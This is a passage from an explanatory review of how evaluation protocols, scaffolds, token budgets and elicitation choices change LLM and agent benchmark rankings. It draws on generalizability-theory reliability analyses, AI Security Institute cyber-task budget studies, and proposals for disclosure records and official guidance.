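CUDABeaver changed one choice at a time, while *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested many combinations of prompt wording, number of worked examples, temperature and scoring method. It ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and related behavior. Four had 48 combinations each, and the fifth had 12.

On each of the five benchmarks, at least one pair of models changed order. All six possible rankings of the three models occurred on XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests. On TruthfulQA, one pair was ranked one way under 47.9 percent of the combinations and the opposite way under most of the rest.

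Some of these reversals occur because some combinations grade by written answers and others by probabilities, which measure different things. With written answers alone, the largest share of opposite results on TruthfulQA fell to 36.1 percent. With probabilities alone, all 12 combinations gave the same ranking.

The counts also include differences of any size. If a model leads another by one question under one protocol and trails it by one under another, that counts as a reversal. With about 295 questions per benchmark, some reversals could easily be due to chance. *SafetyRepro* shows that an evaluator could publish different rankings by choosing among ordinary settings, but it doesn't establish how often the underlying order of the models changed.

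### Which part of a ranking generalizes

A paired test that separates two entries shows only which did better under the protocol used. A user may also want to know whether the same model would do better with another scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* using generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing. They analyzed 22 agent benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index.

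The theory divides the variation in results into variance components:

| Component | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better across tasks and scaffolds |
| Task | Some tasks are easier for every model |
| Scaffold | Some scaffolds help every model |
| Model × task | A model has particular strengths and weaknesses |
| Model × scaffold | A scaffold suits some models better than others |
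| Task × scaffold | A scaffold helps with some tasks more than others |
| Remainder | Combined effects of all three, and randomness |

Which components count as noise depends on the question. If every model attempts the same tasks with the same scaffolds, an easy task or a generally good scaffold helps them all and doesn't change their order. An advantage limited to one task or scaffold can change it. For a test with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

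reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(remainder)/(t × s)]

where V is the variance of each component. Reliability is 1 if the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models and approaches 0 as noise takes over. It also estimates the squared correlation between the measured results and those lasting differences.

More tasks reduce the terms divided by t but leave V(model × scaffold)/s unchanged. Suppose the variances are 1 for the model, 2 for model × task, 0.8 for model × scaffold and 3.3 for the remainder:

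| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.80 |

When models are compared with only two scaffolds, using ten times as many tasks barely makes the ranking more reliable, since a model may lead only because both scaffolds happen to suit it. Doubling the number of scaffolds helps more and requires only twice as many runs, rather than ten times as many.

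When a buyer chooses a complete product whose model always comes with its scaffold, a good match between the two is a real advantage, so the model, scaffold and model × scaffold components all count as signal. The noise consists only of terms that shrink as the number of tasks grows. In the example, if the scaffold variance is 0.5 and the task × scaffold variance is 2, the reliability for complete systems is 0.94 with 50 tasks.

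Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast on the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. The model figures correspond to correlations of about 0.38 and 0.92. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems reliably while providing poor evidence about which underlying model is better.

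Adding unlimited tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Only two of the nine benchmarks could exceed a reliability of 0.75 through additional tasks alone.

Hardy and colleagues also calculate inter-scaffold reliability, which estimates how consistent the models' results are between two scaffolds when both use the same tasks. It resembles the agreement between two examiners marking the same students. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95 percent interval for the lowest runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

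The formula should also apply to other protocol choices, with feedback levels or history depths in place of scaffolds. Adding tasks to CUDABeaver would reduce the standard errors of its scores, but a ranking based on one feedback level would still reflect any advantage that level gives particular models.

Using several benchmarks makes a ranking across varied agent tasks more reliable, for the same reason that using several scaffolds does. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of evaluations.

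The paper's estimates of model ability also matched rankings on four outside benchmarks more closely than a simple average of the leaderboard's scores did. The average tau was 0.79 for the estimates and 0.46 for the simple average. This supports the method, though three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

Several factors may explain the low reliability of the model rankings. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, often a general one and one built for that benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models had results with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, some models scored near zero with the general scaffold, which increases the measured model × scaffold variance.

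Reliability also falls when the models have similar abilities, even if the benchmark hasn't changed. A benchmark that could rank an earlier, more varied group of models may be unable to rank newer ones. Hardy and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the models and scaffolds they studied.

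## Whether a single leaderboard misleads about capability

People use leaderboards to decide which model to buy, which to build on and which might be dangerous. Critics doubt that one score per model can support all these decisions. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's score depends on the protocol.
2. Evaluators can defend more than one protocol for the same benchmark.
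3. A leaderboard contains results from only one of them.
4. Readers take the order of the models as their order of capability.
5. Leaderboards therefore mislead their readers.

In this form, the conclusion doesn't follow, because changing the protocol can change every score without changing the order. The first premise would need to be that defensible protocols rank the models differently. Li and colleagues conclude from CUDABeaver that any default protocol commits a study to one of several defensible rankings. Their results support this for the middle of the ranking, though chance could explain much of the reordering there. GPT-5.4 came first in every published setting, so the default leaderboard didn't mislead readers who only wanted to know which fixer was best.

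### Strong models and small effects

The evidence is mixed on whether evaluation protocol mainly affects the scores of weak or older models. Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences when it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, and the strongest models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro scored about the same with every scaffold. But *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others.

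Models seem to become more sensitive to the token budget as they improve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more consistently. A small fixed budget can therefore understate a strong model's ability more than a weak one's. The objection holds for prompt wording on some tests, but not for protocol choices in general.

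### Equal conditions

When a leaderboard runs every model under the same protocol, no model can win because it had more attempts. But that protocol may suit some models better than others, so alternative protocols may still be needed.

For example, a model's score may depend on the interface through which software sends it requests. Most providers accept a format that OpenAI introduced, so evaluators can test many models with the same code. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports that its model scores 23 points higher on tau-bench through its own interface than through this format. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 percent on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies benefit from higher scores, so independent tests would be better evidence. If MiniMax's figure is right, an evaluator who tested every model the same way, through the common format, would still greatly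 underrate MiniMax's model for customers who use the company's own interface.

Evaluators also can't choose a shared protocol on fairness alone. CUDABeaver applies the same speed thresholds to every fixer, but GPT-5.4's lead shrinks from 22.5 points at a threshold of 0 to 8 points at 1.0. The size of its advantage therefore depends on how much speed matters to the user.

### Whole systems and careful readers

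Users normally deploy a model together with a scaffold, so a buyer choosing between complete products doesn't need to separate the two. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of such products can be highly reliable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this point about deployment, but argue that someone who reads the same table as a ranking of models will credit the model with the scaffold's contribution.

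Even a ranking of products leaves some conditions open, such as the number of attempts. Some leaderboards already include more than one protocol. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for instance, lists the same model with different scaffolds and effort levels.

The remaining premise is that readers take a rank to apply beyond the conditions of the test, though a careful reader may know that it doesn't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe this broader reading as standard practice. They infer this from how leaderboards and papers present scores, not from a survey of readers, so it is unclear how many people are misled.

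Even careful readers need information that a single leaderboard doesn't contain. Suppose a developer wants to use a CUDABeaver fixer with one earlier round in its input and knows that the default is four. The developer can tell that the ranking may not apply, but not which fixer would do best with one round. A leaderboard misleads when the reader is asking about different conditions and the answer would change under them, so whether it misleads depends on what the reader means by capability.

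### Three meanings of capability

"Capability" can refer to at least three quantities, each of which needs a different protocol:

| Meaning | Suitable protocol | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success under fixed conditions | The same scaffold, budget and number of attempts for every model | Is the new model better than the old one in this test? |
| Success as typically deployed | Each model in the product people use, with ordinary settings and realistic feedback | Which product should a company buy? |
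| The most that can be drawn out with effort | Large budgets, many attempts, and prompts and tools adapted to the model | Could a determined user get the model to do this? |

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities. An elicited score is a lower bound on those abilities, because a better prompt or tool might still raise it.

An invented pair of models shows how the answers can differ. The scores are percentages of the same 100 tasks:

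| Conditions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold, one attempt, 1 million tokens | 48 | 42 |
| Each developer's product, one attempt | 45 | 58 |
| Adapted scaffold, ten attempts, 50 million tokens each | 80 | 65 |

Model A does better with the common scaffold, but its product ends each run early to save money. Model B does well in its product because its developer trained it with that product's tools, so a buyer should choose B's product. With a large budget, A keeps finding new solutions while B soon stops improving, so a risk assessor should be more concerned about A. A leaderboard based on any one row would be accurate for that row's conditions but would rank the models in the wrong order for at least one other purpose.

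The 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) advises evaluators always to grade models' outputs in the same way. How far they should standardize the way models produce those outputs depends on the purpose of the test. A model's performance with a prompt that works badly for it is weak evidence of what it could do with a suitable one.

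Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the limits of current capability. However, a product may be designed to save money or time, as in the example, so it can score well below what the model could achieve.

### Budgets in tests of dangerous capabilities

Governments and developers test whether models can help with serious harm, such as attacks on computer networks. A low score may lead developers to release a model with fewer safeguards. If the score is low only because the sampling budget was small, governments and developers will underestimate the risk.

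Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that solves at least 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 15 percent with 2.5 million tokens per task and 24 percent with 50 million. If the developer tests the model only at the smaller budget, it will release the model without the stronger safeguards, although some attackers can afford the larger budget.

In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' hacking abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results at larger budgets. About 8 percent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no tested model could complete The Last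 Ones, a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Small token budgets affect the longest tasks most. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run increased with the time a skilled person would need for the task. The rate of increase is uncertain, because AISI's fitted relationship is at most proportional, while its examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one) imply faster growth. Either way, a fixed limit cuts off attempts at long tasks but not short ones.

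AISI summarizes such results as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need:

| Models | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The most capable models at the time | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The token budget also changes the estimated speed of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had found that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Making the trend 60 percent steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months.

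These figures have two weaknesses. AISI appears to have calculated the low-budget results by counting successes after the cutoff as failures, rather than rerunning the models with a smaller token budget. A model told it has only 2.5 million tokens might use them more efficiently, so the true gap could be smaller. The 14-hour estimate may also go beyond the evidence, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI published its earlier horizons.

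ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI kept a small fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens so that results would remain comparable. Without this limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI also warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

### When larger budgets help

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds outside hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks, five times per task in each of two feedback settings. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced old parts of it with a summary, and a model could submit up to 999 answers. In one setting, the software reported whether each answer was correct or, on the health benchmark, gave a partial score. In the other, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

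The three benchmarks with published token limits illustrate how much the results vary:

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the experiment | Gains beyond the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | Yes |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | Yes |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | No |

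The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. The protocol can also flatten a curve, because a model might reach a limit on turns or lose important information when the software shortens the conversation.

Telling a model when its answer is correct is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked. Nobody could give the same feedback on an open question in medicine or science. The scores with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam therefore measure what a model can do with a perfect checker, which few users have.

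Results at both high and low budgets are useful for risk assessment. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high-budget results show what a well-funded group could achieve, while low-budget results show what people with few resources could achieve. As the price of tokens falls, more people will be able to afford high budgets.

Risk decisions also depend on whether a score crosses a threshold, not on which model ranks first. Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores to be substantially less reliable than rankings on all the benchmarks they studied. A leaderboard could therefore rank models well but still be poor evidence that a model is below a danger threshold.

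### Elicitation can also overstate capability

Trying more prompts does not always make a measurement more accurate. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same tasks, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the 20 scores will be almost four points too high on average.

NAAIMES calls failing to separate tuning from final testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guide suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the benchmark, and calculating the final score from the remaining 20 to 30 percent. These percentages are a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks in each group matters more.

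The split reduces precision. Reserving 20 to 30 percent of CUDABeaver's 213 tasks for the final score would leave 43 to 64 tasks. The standard error of a score of 20 percent would then be five or six percentage points, about twice as large as with the full set. An evaluator with a small benchmark must choose between a well-elicited score with a wide margin of error and a more precise score under default settings.

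Elicitation also involves many decisions. NAAIMES recommends recording which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. Readers can use these records to judge whether evaluators made a serious attempt to get a high score before reporting a low one. According to its *Science of Evaluations*, AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

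### What the remedies cost

Evaluators have several ways to make leaderboards less misleading:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One locked scaffold | Direct comparison under equal conditions | The scaffold may suit some models better |
| The best scaffold for each model | Results closer to what each model can achieve | Unequal effort and overfitting to the benchmark |
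| Curves over budget | Scores for users with different resources | Long runs on tasks the model never solves |
| Several protocols | Evidence about whether the order changes | Many more runs |
| Disclosure records | Readers can see the conditions | No results for other conditions |

Comparing models with the same scaffold usually takes the least work, because evaluators maintain only one piece of software. Giving each model its best scaffold takes more engineering and makes results harder to reproduce. Epoch AI also warns that customizing the scaffold for each model can turn into optimizing it for the benchmark.

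Evaluators can plot score against token budget from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens each success took. Most of the tokens go to failed attempts. Suppose a model with a limit of 1 million tokens per task solves 60 of 100 tasks, using an average of 0.5 million on each, and reaches the limit on the other 40. The test takes 70 million tokens. If the limit is 10 million and the model solves ten more tasks with an average of 4 million each, the test takes 370 million, of which 300 million go to the 30 tasks it never solves.

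AISI is trying to limit this cost by predicting high-budget results from cheaper runs and by defining minimum informative budgets, beyond which a model no longer reaches harder tasks. Until those predictions prove accurate, evaluators can stop at a budget they can afford and report whether the curve was still rising.

Testing under several protocols is the most direct way to see whether the ranking of models changes, but the number of combinations grows quickly, as it did for CUDABeaver. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a smaller minimum of two models and two scaffolds, with everything else held constant. They ran three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per combination. When they compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, the order reversed in six of nine comparisons.

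These reversals are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one result out of 200. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also chose models with similar scores and designed scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate. These choices help explain why changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points within a scaffold.

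*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* calls for reporting score ranges across reasonable variations in evaluation instead of single scores. But ranges alone can hide a consistent ranking. Suppose model A scores 30, 40 and 50 percent under three protocols and model B scores 25, 35 and 45. Their ranges overlap widely, but A leads by five points under every protocol. Evaluators should therefore publish the score under each protocol as well as the range.

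### Records of the protocol

Disclosure costs little compared with additional runs. Dai and colleagues designed a machine-readable record for program repair that separates the task given to a system from the system itself:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Repair task | The environment, the initial input, who finds the fault, the permitted actions, the feedback and the final tests |
| System | The model version, how it selects actions and repairs, its budget, and run details such as random seeds |

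The record has separate entries for the files in the environment, the initial prompt, the permitted actions and the information those actions return. This separates what exists from what the model can see. For example, a project may contain a file of tests that the prompt never mentions, but a model allowed to open any file can still read them.

In six of the ten settings that Dai and colleagues examined, the studies did not make clear which project files the system could read. In four, they did not state a common resource limit. Dai and colleagues marked missing information as unclear and never assumed a default. These gaps could be more common elsewhere, because they included only studies that described their methods in some detail. They also worked from the published descriptions, so some of the missing details might be in the studies' code.

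This record could confuse readers of CUDABeaver because Dai and colleagues count token limits and other budgets as part of the system, while Li and colleagues count the way a fixer uses its attempts as part of the protocol. A run with 1 attempt and a run with 200 could therefore count as the same repair task in one record and as different protocols in the other. Either treatment works if the record lists the number of attempts, but records in different formats are hard to combine.

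Li and colleagues also propose an evaluation card for reporting the protocol behind each pass@k score and list it as a contribution, but they do not specify its fields. Their paper omits details about CUDABeaver that a useful card would include, such as what feedback levels L1 and L2 contain, whether a correct but slow program ends the repair loop, and why GLM-4.7 has two different scores under the default protocol.

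Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further and argue that comparisons of models on long tasks are invalid unless evaluators disclose the scaffold. They propose that every submission to an agent benchmark include a Harness Card covering the execution environment and its limits, tools, context handling, retry and stopping rules, logs, output checks, and permissions.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a stronger case for disclosing scaffolds than for their claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. Readers need to know the scaffold whenever it could plausibly change a score by as much as the difference between two models, even if the model usually matters more. The researchers concede that disclosure alone may not stop developers from choosing a scaffold that favors their model. Companies also compete through their scaffolds and may resist publishing the details.

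A complete record of an evaluation's settings can still be inaccurate. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through different providers, one of them did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who recorded "high effort" would have described the test incorrectly, even though that was the setting requested. Other providers cut off responses early or returned errors. Detecting such problems requires the logs of the run as well as a list of settings.

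### Official guidance

Government guidance now covers many of these details, though much of it is voluntary. NIST's draft AI 800-2, open for comment until March 31, 2026, sets out practices for automated benchmark evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes these practices as voluntary. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, addresses statistical uncertainty. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that statistical models called generalized linear mixed models often measure this uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

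NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft with more specific advice on reporting. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the test code version and all protocol settings, and keep the full logs. They should also state how they combined several attempts into one score and whether the model's safeguards were active. The guide suggests an average for typical performance and a worst-case measure for risk assessment.

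The guide doesn't cover scaffold design in depth because it leaves detailed advice on agents to other documents, including the NIST draft. It notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. A score from one protocol cannot establish this without further evidence.

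NAAIMES does not prescribe a single protocol for all evaluations. It leaves open which of its recommendations evaluators with little money should follow first, and whether cheaper versions of a test that use less computation count as good practice.
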